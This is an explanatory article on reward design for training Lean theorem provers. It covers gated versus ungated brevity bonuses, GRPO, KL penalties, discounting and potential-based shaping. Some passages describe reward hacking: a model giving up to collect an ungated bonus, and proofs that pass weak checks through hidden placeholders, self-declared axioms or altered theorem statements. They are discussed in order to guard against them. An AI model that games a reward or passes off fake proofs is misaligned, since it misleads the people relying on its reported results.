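# Rewarding Proof Length, Style and Efficiency Only After the Proof Checker Accepts

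## How provers are trained on a checker's verdict, and why designers add a bonus

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step against fixed logical rules. Most recent language-model provers use one called Lean. Because Lean can check a proof without human help, developers also use it for training. The model attempts a theorem, Lean accepts or rejects the attempt, and the training algorithm makes accepted attempts more likely. This form of reinforcement learning has produced models that prove olympiad problems.

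Many of the resulting proofs are correct but very long. Some designers therefore add a reward bonus for proofs that are short, readable or quick to check. They often give the bonus only when Lean has accepted the proof, so that the model does not sacrifice correctness for brevity.

### A small proof in Lean

The theorem below is a school algebra exercise from miniF2F, a standard collection of competition problems. The three-line proof comes from *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a model that shortens Lean proofs. Lean ignores the comments after the double dashes.

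```
theorem mathd_algebra_338 (a b c : ℝ)
    (h₁ : 3 * a + b + c = -3)
    (h₂ : a + 3 * b + c = 9)
    (h₃ : a + b + 3 * c = 19) :
    a * b * c = -56 := by          -- the statement ends here
  have : a = -4 := by linarith     -- find a
  subst_vars                       -- put -4 in place of a
  nlinarith                        -- deal with b and c
```

Everything up to `:= by` is the theorem statement. It introduces three real numbers, assumes three equations and claims that the product of the numbers is −56. The three lines after it are tactics, commands from which Lean builds the proof. The first introduces an intermediate claim, a = −4, and proves it with `linarith`, a tactic for linear arithmetic. By hand, one can add the three equations to get 5(a + b + c) = 25, so a + b + c = 5, and subtract this from the first equation to get 2a = −8. The second tactic replaces a with −4 everywhere.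 The last, `nlinarith`, extends `linarith` by also multiplying facts together, and it completes the proof.

Lean turns these tactics into a proof term, a complete derivation in its underlying logic, through a step called elaboration. The kernel, a small trusted program inside Lean, then checks the proof term against the statement. The tactics never reach the kernel, as Aryal (2026) explains in *Studying proof data with proof theory*. A tactic can therefore be slow, clumsy or faulty without letting a false theorem through, because the kernel rejects any invalid term it produces. Users can also export a proof and check it independently, as Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), pointed out in the talk *Lean*.

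An attempt counts as a verified proof (V = 1) if the kernel accepts it as a complete proof of the stated theorem, and V = 0 otherwise. A file can also compile when it proves something easier or when a placeholder called `sorry` covers a gap, so compiling alone does not make V = 1. Gu and colleagues ran a separate tool on the longest of their shortened proofs to confirm that each still matched the original specification.

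### Turning the verdict into a reward

Some provers write one tactic at a time and consult Lean after each, while others write the whole proof and submit it once. *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a report on a ByteDance prover, describes both kinds. Whole-proof generation is simpler to reason about. *Leanabell-Prover* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likens it to code generation, because the amount of computation is predictable but the model gets no feedback as it writes. Newer systems fall between the two. ByteDance's later prover, described in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), submits one lemma at a time and can call its tools up to 28 times per attempt. Its training reward still depends only on whether it completes a valid proof.

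A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. Given a theorem x, it therefore assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible text y. This distribution is the policy, and training changes it. The success rate p is the chance that a single sampled attempt is a verified proof, which equals the sum of the probabilities of all verified proofs of x.

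Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the average of a number called the reward. The binary reward is V, which is 1 for a verified proof and 0 for anything else. Its average over attempts is the success rate p, so maximizing the expected binary reward maximizes the success rate.

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a binary success signal on completed proofs as typical of the field, and most published recipes use something close to it. Chen and colleagues give a reward of 1 or 0, with a formatting penalty that encourages the model to write lemmas before the main theorem. *Seed-Prover 1.5* uses 1 and −1, which equals 2V − 1 and so ranks policies in the same order as a reward of 1 or 0. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, also score individual tactics, so a failed attempt can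 earn some credit for the steps before its first error. Every tactic in a verified proof still scores 1, whether or not the proof needed it. Lean printed warnings about unnecessary steps in some of the proofs it accepted for Zhang and colleagues, who chose to ignore them, so a padded proof earned the full reward.

Provers have a second measure of success besides p. A user can sample many attempts and keep any one that Lean accepts, so what often matters is pass@N, the probability that at least one of N attempts is a verified proof. For independent attempts at one theorem,

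pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With p = 0.01, a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time, but at least one of 100 attempts succeeds 63% of the time. Training can improve one of these measures while barely changing the other. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 helps someone who samples once but leaves pass@512 at practically 1. Raising p from 1/512 to 2/512 adds only about 0.2 percentage points to the single-attempt success rate, yet it lifts pass@512 from 63% to 87%. This second kind of gain comes from making rare correct proofs more common. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) found that standard training tends to neglect such proofs.

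### The GRPO advantage and the KL penalty

Much of this work uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each theorem it samples a group of attempts from the current policy, often 32 of them, and collects their rewards. It then gives attempt i an advantage, a signed number that determines whether training makes the attempt more or less likely:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

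Suppose that 4 of 8 attempts are verified proofs. The rewards are four 1s and four 0s, and their mean is 1/2. Every reward lies exactly 1/2 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is 1/2 as well. Each verified proof gets an advantage of (1 − 1/2) / (1/2) = +1, and each failure gets −1. (Code that computes the standard deviation with 7 in the denominator instead of 8 gives ±0.94.)

The size of each attempt's advantage depends on how hard the theorem is for the current model. If only 1 attempt in 8 succeeds, the mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If all 8 succeed or all 8 fail, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing about that theorem from the rewards. When computing updates, He and colleagues leave out such groups.

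The algorithm raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the others. To limit the change in one round of updates, it ignores an attempt once its probability has moved by a set fraction in the favoured direction (20% in the setup of Zhang and colleagues).

Many recipes add a further brake, the KL penalty. It charges the model for moving its output distribution away from that of a reference model π₀, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The quantity to maximise becomes

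expected reward − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over attempts drawn from π, and τ sets the strength of the charge. Suppose the reference model writes only two proofs of some theorem, both verified, each with probability 1/2. A policy that writes the first 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time has a KL of 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, or about 0.37. At τ = 0.02 the charge is 0.007. That is tiny, but under the binary reward the move earns nothing at all, so the best policy keeps the reference model's even split. With no penalty, every split between the two proofs is equally good, and the one that training arrives at depends on the accidents of sampling and optimisation.

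He and colleagues began with a KL penalty strength of 0.02 and raised it to 0.10 after finding that a stronger penalty helped keep pass@N from deteriorating. Zhang and colleagues used no KL penalty.

### What the binary reward leaves out

Problem A1 of the 1968 Putnam competition asks for a proof that 22/7 − π equals a certain integral. Gu and colleagues print two Lean proofs of it. The first, by a model called Goedel-Prover-V2, is 1,097 tokens long, not counting comments and line breaks. The second, which their own model produced by repeatedly shortening the first, is 76 tokens long. The kernel accepts both, so both receive a binary reward of 1, and they would get the same advantage if they appeared in the same GRPO group. Similarly, the three-line proof of the algebra exercise above is 11 tokens long and replaced a machine-written proof of 214 tokens.

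Longer theorems give more extreme cases. Seed-Prover's Lean proof of Problem 1 from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad ran to 4,357 lines, and Gu and colleagues report that it had 16 times as many characters as the informal proof. They say the provers wrote convoluted proofs full of redundant steps because training rewarded only correctness.

This explanation is probably right but incomplete, because a reward that ignores length does not by itself favour long proofs. Some of the length must have another cause. It may come from the starting model's habits, or from padding that helps an attempt pass. The long proofs in *ProofOptimizer* contain chains of tactics wrapped in `try`, a command that lets a tactic fail without making the whole proof fail. A chain of fallbacks gives an attempt more ways to succeed, and the binary reward does not penalize the extra text. Machine-written proofs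 can also be short. Aryal recalls that more than a third of the proofs from the first language-model prover for Lean were shorter than those in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human contributors wrote and reviewed.

Attempts can get shorter during training without a bonus for brevity. *Seed-Prover 1.5* reports a training run in which the average attempt fell from about 28,000 tokens to about 17,000. Those tokens include the model's reasoning and its exchanges with its tools, so the drop is weak evidence about the length of the finished proofs.

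Three practical reasons for wanting better proofs recur in this literature. The first is that people have to read them. *ProofJudge* (2026) lists what Mathlib's reviewers look for, including sensible naming, general lemmas and, above all, proofs that break into parts others can reuse. Machine-written proofs often fall short on these points, and reviewers' workload grows as such proofs become easier to produce. Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems wrote with little line-by-line human review, already has 6.5 million lines, nearly three times as many as Mathlib (Asher and Pellegrino, *Lean Census*, 2026).

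Another reason to add a bonus is to reduce checking time. Slow proofs are a particular nuisance in a large library, because users have to compile it. Designers often measure speed in heartbeats, Lean's deterministic count of checking work, because clock time varies with what else the machine is running.

Developers also reuse proofs as training data for the next model. Gu and colleagues suspected that models learn less well from convoluted proofs, and a preliminary experiment gave this some support.

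These aims can conflict. *Lean Refactor* (2026) observes that a short proof may call a tactic that takes Lean a long time to run, while a faster one may be long. Length is also an imperfect proxy for readability. *Proof-Refactor* (2026) warns that rewarding brevity can favour golfing, or squeezing code into as little space as possible, over intermediate lemmas that help the reader. Length is still popular, largely because it is easier to compute than readability. Whichever quality designers choose, they usually convert it into an auxiliary score b between 0 and 1 and add a multiple of b to the reward.

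If b were added to the reward unconditionally, a model that rarely succeeds could reliably collect the bonus by writing very little, or even an empty output that proves nothing. The gate, the rule that b counts only when V = 1, stops failed attempts from earning the bonus. It is less clear whether a bonus given only after acceptance leaves the best policy for proving theorems intact. If it does, the bonus might still change which proofs the model explores during training and which of several correct proofs it ends up writing.

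## The ways to write a reward that pays only after verification

Designers can combine a proof's quality with the kernel's verdict in several ways, and small changes to the formula can create an incentive to fail. To compare the formulas, let quality be brevity, b = 1 − length/200, with length in tokens. A 20-token proof then has b = 0.9 and a 200-token proof has b = 0. Longer proofs should also get b = 0, because otherwise a 600-token proof would have b = −2 and the bonus would become a heavy deduction.

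### Eight rewards for the same four attempts

The ungated bonus, V + βb, adds the brevity score b to the verdict V, and the weight β sets how much brevity counts. The gated bonus, V(1 + βb), multiplies everything by V, so a failed attempt gets 0 whatever its length. The two formulas differ only in the reward they give failed attempts.

The table applies these two formulas and six others to one failed attempt and three verified proofs. The weight β is 0.5 except where the table shows 1.5, and c = 1 − b is the length penalty. In the discount row, each token is one step, so T is the length in tokens. In the last row, s is a readability score, set to 0.8 for every attempt, and q is 1 if b is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

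| Reward | Formula | Failed, 10 tokens | Verified, 20 tokens | Verified, 80 tokens | Verified, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | V | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ungated bonus | V + 0.5b | 0.475 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Gated bonus | V(1 + 0.5b) | 0 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Gated penalty | V(1 − 0.5c) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Gated penalty, too heavy | V(1 − 1.5c) | 0 | 0.85 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
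| Gated score with no floor | V·b | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Discount | V·0.99ᵀ | 0 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Gates in sequence | V(1 + 0.5b + 0.25qs) | 0 | 1.65 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

The ungated bonus gives the failed attempt 0.475 because it is only 10 tokens long. Every verified proof in that row gets more, but a model that rarely succeeds can still get a higher average reward by giving up. Suppose a model proves a hard theorem on 10% of its attempts, in 80 tokens, and uses 200 tokens whenever it fails. Trying earns 0.1 × 1.30 = 0.13 on average, while writing 10 useless tokens earns 0.475 every time. Under the gated bonus, trying still earns 0.13 on average and giving up earns nothing.

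Ungated sums occur in theorem proving. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Bodla and Yang, 2026) describes a tree search that breaks a theorem into subgoals. It scores each subgoal by adding a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, to the fraction of proof attempts that compile. A subgoal with a rating of 0.9 and no compiling proof scores 0.9, more than the 0.8 for a subgoal with a rating of 0.3 and half its attempts compiling. The sum does limited harm in a search, because it only determines where the next attempts go and the model's weights stay fixed. It can also help, since a good intermediate step may not lead to a proof straight away. In training, the same sum would reinforce plans that get high ratings and prove nothing. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) does train its model, and it adds a score based on the number of tactics to its reward for success or failure.

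The gate also works for qualities other than length. For example, He et al. use it to favour verified proofs that the model was unlikely to write.

### Bonuses, penalties and the floor

A penalty sounds harsher than a bonus, but the two can be the same reward on different scales. Substituting b = 1 − c into the gated bonus gives

V(1 + βb) = V(1 + β − βc) = (1 + β) · V(1 − β′c), where β′ = β/(1 + β).

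A reward with a bonus of weight 0.5 therefore equals 1.5 times a reward with a penalty of weight 1/3. Similarly, the reward in the table with a penalty of weight 0.5 equals half of a reward with a bonus of weight 1.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy has the highest expected reward. It does not change GRPO's advantages either, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. But with a KL penalty, multiplying the rewards by 1.5 while leaving the penalty coefficient τ alone has the same effect on the best policy as dividing τ by 1.5, so a designer who switches between the two forms should rescale τ by the same factor as the rewards.

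The matching penalty weight β′ stays below 1 however large the bonus weight β becomes. A penalty weight of exactly 1 gives V(1 − c), which is V·b, and a weight above 1 has no bonus equivalent. The three forms differ in their floor, the lowest reward that a verified proof can receive. The floor is 1 for the gated bonus, 1 minus the penalty weight for the gated penalty, and 0 for V·b. The floor condition requires the floor to exceed the reward for failure.

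Breaking the condition directly affects training. Under V·b, the 200-token proof earns the same 0 as a failure. If the model's only proofs of a theorem are that long, every reward in the GRPO group is 0 and the model learns nothing from them. The penalty with weight 1.5 is worse. In a group with one 200-token proof and seven failures, the proof gets an advantage of −2.65 and each failure gets +0.38, so training makes the only correct attempt less likely.

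Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, built the floor condition into a reward for ordinary mathematics problems, where a program checks the final answer and the penalty applies to the length of the model's whole response. Their reward is

1 − α · σ((length − mean) / standard deviation)

for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with α at least 0 and strictly less than 1. The mean and standard deviation come from the correct answers to the same problem, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. However long a correct answer is, its reward stays above 1 − α.

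Applied to the three verified proofs in the table with α = 0.5, this formula gives 0.87, 0.78 and 0.60. The mean length is 100 tokens and the standard deviation is about 75, so the 80-token proof counts as slightly short. Among proofs of 20 and 30 tokens, it would count as long and earn less. This relative scale suits a training set of mixed difficulty because theorems that need long proofs don't automatically incur a large penalty. Its drawback is that a proof's reward depends on which other proofs the model found.

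A simpler version subtracts a fixed amount per token. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, write it as 1 − γ · length for correct answers and 0 otherwise, and note that γ has to be small. To meet the floor condition when the model may write up to 16,384 tokens, γ must be below 1/16,384, or about 0.00006. A designer who later raises the token limit without lowering γ can break the condition without noticing.

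A missing floor does little harm in some settings. Gu and colleagues reward their proof-shortening model by the fraction it cuts from an existing proof, so a valid rewrite that saves nothing earns 0, the same as an invalid one. That is reasonable when the user already has a verified proof to fall back on, but it would be a poor choice for training a model to find proofs. Whether a reward of 0 is too low also depends on the reward for failure. Failure earns −1 in *Seed-Prover 1.5*, so a verified proof worth 0 would still score higher than a failed attempt.

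Some designers want to give failed attempts partial credit, so that the model can learn from theorems it never proves. They can still keep verified proofs on top by leaving a gap. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained models to write programs together with proofs that the programs meet a specification. Their base score, between 0 and 1, is a weighted fraction of the separate claims that the verifier managed to establish. Full verification adds 2, changing the specification subtracts 1 and removes the bonus, and assuming something that needed proof subtracts 3. The resulting ranges are:

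- 2 to 3 for a verified program with its specification intact
- 0 to 1 for an honest partial attempt
- −1 to 0 for a program that verifies only because the model changed the specification
- −1.5 for never submitting anything
- −2 or less for a program that relies on an unproved assumption

The penalty for never submitting is there because a model that has learned to expect scores near zero might otherwise stop submitting. On a set of code-generation problems, this reward led to a 93.5% verification rate, against 71.0% for a binary reward under otherwise identical settings, so partial credit can help. The gap keeps individual attempts correctly ranked, but the problem with ungated bonuses can still arise across many attempts. A policy that always establishes nearly every claim but never finishes a proof averages almost 1, while one that verifies 30% of its programs and gets 0 for the rest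 averages at most 0.9.

### Discounts and charges per step

Discounting is an older way to favour short solutions. A verified proof of T steps earns γᵀ, with γ slightly below 1, and a failure earns 0. Every verified proof therefore scores higher than every failure, so the floor condition holds for any limit on length. But the floor can be very low, since a 200-step proof earns only 0.13 with γ = 0.99.

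This can lead training to prefer a less reliable method. Suppose a model can attempt a theorem by a 10-step route that works 30% of the time or a 100-step route that works 60% of the time. With γ = 0.99 the expected rewards are

- short route: 0.3 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.27
- long route: 0.6 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22.

The policy that maximizes this reward takes the short route, even though the long route is twice as likely to work, because the 90 extra steps shrink the reward by a factor of about 2.5. Raising γ above roughly 0.9923 makes the long route better. The right γ therefore depends on how proof length and success rate trade off for each theorem, which a designer rarely knows in advance.

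Penalizing each step as the model takes it also penalizes failed attempts. Suppose a verified proof gives a reward of 1, each tactic subtracts 0.01, and an attempt at some theorem takes 50 tactics and succeeds with probability 0.3. The expected reward is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Stopping immediately gives 0, so giving up is the best choice unless the success rate exceeds 50%. If the designer penalizes only verified proofs, the expected reward is 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15, so trying is better than giving up.

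The charge on every attempt is really the ungated bonus again. With c = 1 − b,

V − βc = V + βb − β,

and subtracting the constant β from all rewards does not alter which policy is best. A designer who would never pay a bonus for failed attempts can end up doing the equivalent by charging for length.

AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, nevertheless penalizes every step. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (Cosler, Cremers and colleagues, 2026), which adopts this scheme for the security-protocol verifier Tamarin, gives the basic penalty as −1 per proof step. It also reports that AlphaProof learns only from problems it has fully solved. If failed searches supply no training examples, the model cannot learn from them that stopping early reduces the penalty. The penalty then mainly affects which steps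 the model comes to prefer among those that lead to proofs, much as a gated penalty would.

When the search chooses its next step, it converts the per-step penalty back into a discount. Following AlphaProof, Cosler and colleagues convert an estimated value v into γ^(−1−v). If the model expects T more steps with a penalty of 1 each, then v = −T and the converted value is γ^(T−1). They convert it because v has no lower limit, whereas the converted value stays on a scale that the search can weigh against the probabilities the model assigns to possible steps. When a proof splits into cases, their search uses the lowest value among the cases, so the penalty depends on the branch with the largest expected penalty and not on the total size of the proof.

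Their system learns from completed parts of proofs as well as from whole proofs. On each of the 16 protocol models, its proofs were on average no longer than those from Tamarin's built-in heuristics, and on one 5G model the average size fell from 9,532 to 17. The penalty on each step may explain only part of this improvement, because the built-in heuristics always commit to the top-ranked step, while the new system compares alternatives. Its proofs were usually shorter than those from heuristics that experts wrote by hand, but on the 5G AKA protocol they were longer, with an average size of 119 compared with 73.

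*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier prover that favours small proofs without including length in its values. The value of a goal is treated as the probability that the model can prove it. After a successful search, the researchers select the smallest proof found and train the model on its tactics. They measure size by the tactics' total processor time for Lean, and by the number of steps for the other two systems in their experiments. Failed searches supply no tactics to imitate, so the preference for small proofs applies only after a search succeeds.

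Lample and colleagues also trained models without the preference for small proofs. On Equations, an environment they built for proving mathematical identities, the success rate was 40.6% when they trained on all proofs of the solved goals and 78.1% when they trained on only the smallest. On Metamath, a proof system with very little automation, the gain on test theorems was smaller, from 54.8% to 57.4% when they used only proofs of the full theorem. They made no such comparison in Lean. Still, preferring small proofs evidently need not lower the success rate, perhaps because larger proofs contain pointless steps that the model would otherwise learn to copy.

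The Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a Lean prover, uses a milder form of this selection. It keeps one verified attempt per problem for the initial round of training. To keep the examples varied, it samples that attempt with weights that favour shorter attempts or those with fewer tool calls, instead of always taking the shortest.

### Several gates in sequence

A designer with more than one auxiliary score can make each depend on the one before. In the last row of the table, readability counts only if the kernel has accepted the proof and the proof has at most 100 tokens. The 200-token proof is as readable as the others but gets no readability reward.

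*Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) developed this idea for models that repair software. The method ranks the parts of the reward by priority and sets a lower-priority part to 0 unless the higher-priority part passes a threshold. The top-priority part is the outcome reward, which is 10 if the repair passes the tests, 0 if it fails them, −1 if it changes nothing and −2 if the model never submits. Lower-priority parts include a reward of 0.1 for a correctly formatted action.

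Thresholds need care. Sun and colleagues set the outcome threshold at 0, which is also the reward for a failed repair. Their formula withholds the smaller rewards from a failed repair, but their verbal definition counts a reward equal to the threshold as a pass. An implementation that followed the verbal definition would give format rewards to repairs that do not work. Thresholds on continuous scores also create jumps. In the table's last formula, a 100-token proof receives 1.45 and a 101-token proof about 1.25, so cutting that one token raises the reward more than cutting a 180-token proof to 101. Strict priority avoids such thresholds by comparing success rates first and using the auxiliary score only to break ties.

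### What must be true before the gate opens

All these formulas assume that V is right. A faulty check is more damaging with a bonus than without one, because a fake proof is often shorter than a real one and so earns a higher reward. For Lean, V = 1 should require four things:

1. The kernel accepts the complete proof.
2. Neither the proof nor anything it depends on contains a placeholder such as `sorry`.
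3. The proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. The theorem is the one the designer asked for.

Searching the text for the word `sorry` does not establish the second condition. Bodla and Yang examined proofs that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B wrote for Putnam competition problems. Some compiled and passed the text search but still depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom that Lean uses internally to fill a gap. With 128 attempts per problem, their audit removed 8 apparent successes from ordinary sampling and 19 from their tree search. The model's developers had earlier traced such proofs to a fault in Lean 4.9.0, where the `apply?` tactic could leave a gap without reporting it. Project settings can hide gaps too. *Compile-Gated Lean Proof Refactoring with Enterprise Agent Practices* (2026) describes a physics library that turns off Lean's warning about `sorry`. The paper's acceptance rule turns the warning back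 on for every check.

Lean's `#print axioms` command is a better test. It lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those that enter through other theorems. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* names `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound` as the standard axioms. A proof that depends on any other axiom should be rejected, since a model could otherwise declare the desired result as an axiom and cite it. This rule also excludes proofs that trust the output of compiled code, which appear under `Lean.trustCompiler`. Such proofs can be much faster to check, so a speed bonus would push a model towards them if they were accepted.

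Checking the statement takes more than matching its text, because a proof can begin with exactly the right text and still prove something else if earlier lines have changed what the notation means. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* parses the code and compares its structure with the original statement, looking for altered theorems and unusual surrounding code. The strongest option in the Lean Language Reference is a tool called comparator, which builds the proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox and compares the proved statement with a trusted copy. The manual recommends comparator for high-risk uses such as proof competitions with large rewards, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones. Reinforcement learning is also a high-risk use, because it makes any trick that passes the check more common.

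Even a sound gate has a time limit, because a training system has to stop checking at some point. A correct proof that exceeds the limit counts as a failure, so the binary reward crudely favors proofs that check quickly, even without a speed bonus.

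## Whether the gate keeps the best policy intact

With the gate and a proper floor, every verified proof gets a higher reward than every failure. But training selects among policies, and each policy produces a different mix of proofs and failures. Whether the bonus harms the best policy depends largely on what the model can learn.

### A model that can write anything

For a single theorem that has a proof within the token limit, we assume that training can give the model any probability distribution over texts. Under the binary reward, a policy is then optimal exactly when it assigns all of its probability to verified proofs.

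The gated bonus V(1 + βb) cannot make any other policy optimal. Consider a policy whose success rate p lies strictly between 0 and 1, and let m be the average score of its verified proofs. Failures earn nothing, so its expected reward is

p(1 + βm).

If we remove all the probability on failed texts and scale up the verified proofs in proportion until the total is 1 again, the mix of verified proofs stays the same. So m does too, and the expected reward rises to 1 + βm. The original policy was therefore not optimal. A policy with p = 0 isn't optimal either, because it earns 0, which is less than a policy earns by always writing some verified proof. So every optimal policy under the gated bonus writes only verified proofs, which makes it optimal under the binary reward too.

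A policy that is optimal under the binary reward may not be optimal under the gated bonus. Suppose the theorem has just two proofs, of 20 and 80 tokens, which earn 1.45 and 1.30 with the bonus at β = 0.5. Any split of probability between them is optimal under the binary reward, but with the gated bonus, any probability on the longer proof lowers the average reward, so the only optimal policy always writes the shorter one. In general, the policies that remain optimal are those that write only the highest-scoring verified proofs.

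This result is reassuring, but it is not a reason to prefer the gate, because an ungated bonus with β below 1 gives the same result. A failed attempt then earns at most β, while every verified proof earns at least 1. So for a provable theorem, an unrestricted policy still does best by writing only the highest-scoring verified proofs, and the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

Guarantees about single attempts have the same limitation. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) proves a "safe reward shaping" theorem for another bonus that depends on a verifier. Apart from formatting penalties, the theorem amounts to the floor condition, which does not determine the best policy when the model cannot succeed every time.

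### Rewards that keep every optimal policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add rewards without removing any optimal policy. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a prover, a state is the theorem together with the text written so far. A step from s to s′ then earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor.

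Klassen's lecture on the paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrates the idea with a cyclist who loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at a goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal but subtracts nothing for steps away from it. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the cyclist can earn more by going round in circles forever than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm saw this happen in a 1998 bicycle simulation, where the agent circled its starting point. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step back loses the 3 points that the step forward earned.

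The same cancellation happens over a whole proof. With γ = 1, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the final potential minus the initial one. The theorem requires the potential to be 0 after the attempt ends. Suppose the potential is 0.2 at the start of a three-tactic proof, 0.5 after the first tactic and 0.8 after the second. The extra rewards are 0.3, 0.3 and −0.8, which add up to −0.2. The total is also −0.2 for a 300-tactic proof of the same statement and for a failed attempt. Every policy's expected reward therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

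For the same reason, potential-based shaping can only change how quickly a model learns, not whether it ends up favouring short proofs. Setting the final potential to βVb and all the others to 0 gives exactly the gated bonus, but this breaks the theorem's condition on the final potential.

The two uses of shaping closest to proof length both stay within this limit. *Length Value Model* (2026) suggests deriving a potential from a model that predicts length token by token, and notes that such shaping does not directly reward short outputs. The guarantee also requires the potential to stay fixed while the policy trains. Kim and Yun sketch a potential for Lean that rises as error-free tactics accumulate and collapses at the first error. They present it as an ideal because it requires the true value of every partial proof.

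### When success and brevity compete

Real models cannot succeed at will. A model may not be able to tell in advance which of two strategies will prove a theorem, and a change to its weights that makes one kind of proof more likely also affects its other outputs. The expected reward p(1 + βm) then allows a higher score to make up for a lower success rate. With β = 0.5, compare two policies:

- p = 0.5 and m = 1: expected reward 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75
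- p = 0.6 and m = 0: expected reward 0.6 × 1 = 0.60.

The gated bonus selects the policy that fails more often, even though every verified proof still earns more than every failure. For brevity, m = 1 is an extreme case because no real proof has length 0, but m = 0.9 gives 0.725 and selects the same policy.

Discounting creates the same conflict, as the 10-step and 100-step routes showed. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it disappears if the model can choose only from a finite list of policies and γ is close enough to 1. The best discounted policy then has the highest success rate on the list and, among policies that tie on success, the shortest successful attempts on average. To see why, write ε = 1 − γ and let L be the average length of a successful attempt. For small ε, the expected reward is approximately

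p(1 − ε(L − 1)).

This is a gated length penalty. As ε shrinks, the length term eventually becomes too small to make up for any gap in p.

A gated bonus behaves the same way. If the best success rate on the list is p* and every less successful policy has a rate at least δ lower, any β below δ/(p* − δ) keeps a policy with success rate p* ranked first. In the example with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, this limit is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

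But a neural network's weights vary continuously, so there may be no smallest gap. For example, in one family of policies, raising the average score to t might lower the success rate to 0.6 − t². Near t = 0 the score rises much faster than success falls, so some shortening raises the expected reward however small β is. At β = 0.1 the optimum has t ≈ 0.03 and a success rate of 0.599. At β = 0.5 it has t ≈ 0.14 and a success rate of 0.581. Every positive β lowers the success rate in this example, but the loss grows roughly with β², so it is negligible when β is small.

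Ayoub and colleagues recover a finite list of policies by considering the deployed model, which always writes its most probable next token. Training still adjusts continuous probabilities, so their theorem does not show that training finds the best policy on the list. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, discounting cut the average response of Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct from 218 tokens to 170 and left accuracy at 91.1%. But they reported only discounts that had matched the undiscounted run's accuracy during training, so similar test accuracy is not surprising. When they tried a range of discounts on a smaller model, strong discounting sometimes lowered accuracy.

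*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* found that accuracy in mathematics and coding peaked at an intermediate output length, so shortening outputs past some point lowers accuracy. Both papers measured responses that include the model's reasoning. A bonus for a short finished Lean proof may conflict less with success, because the model can still reason at length before writing it.

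### How much success the bonus can cost

The gate limits the damage even when success and brevity compete. Let p* be the highest success rate that any available policy achieves, and let m* be that policy's average score. Let p₁ and m₁ be the success rate and average score of the policy with the highest gated reward. Since scores lie between 0 and 1,

p₁(1 + β) ≥ p₁(1 + βm₁) ≥ p*(1 + βm*) ≥ p*.

The middle step holds because no policy has a higher gated reward than the first one. Dividing by 1 + β gives

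p₁ ≥ p*/(1 + β).

For the ungated bonus, failed attempts count towards the average score too. Let B₂ be the average score over all attempts for the policy with the highest ungated reward, p₂ its success rate, and B* the corresponding average for the most successful policy. Then

p₂ + β ≥ p₂ + βB₂ ≥ p* + βB* ≥ p*,

so p₂ ≥ p* − β. The gated optimum can lose at most a fixed fraction of the best success rate, while the ungated optimum can lose a fixed amount. The table compares the guarantees for β = 0.1.

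| Best attainable success rate | Gated optimum, at least | Ungated optimum, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.818 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.455 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.091 | no guarantee |
| 0.02 | 0.018 | no guarantee |

The gate matters little for a theorem the model can prove 90% of the time, but at p* = 0.02 the ungated formula gives −0.08, which guarantees no successes. Without the gate, giving up earns about 0.1 every time, while a policy that uses 200 tokens per attempt and succeeds 2% of the time earns 0.02. To guarantee a success rate of 0.018 without the gate, the designer would have to cut β from 0.1 to about 0.0018.

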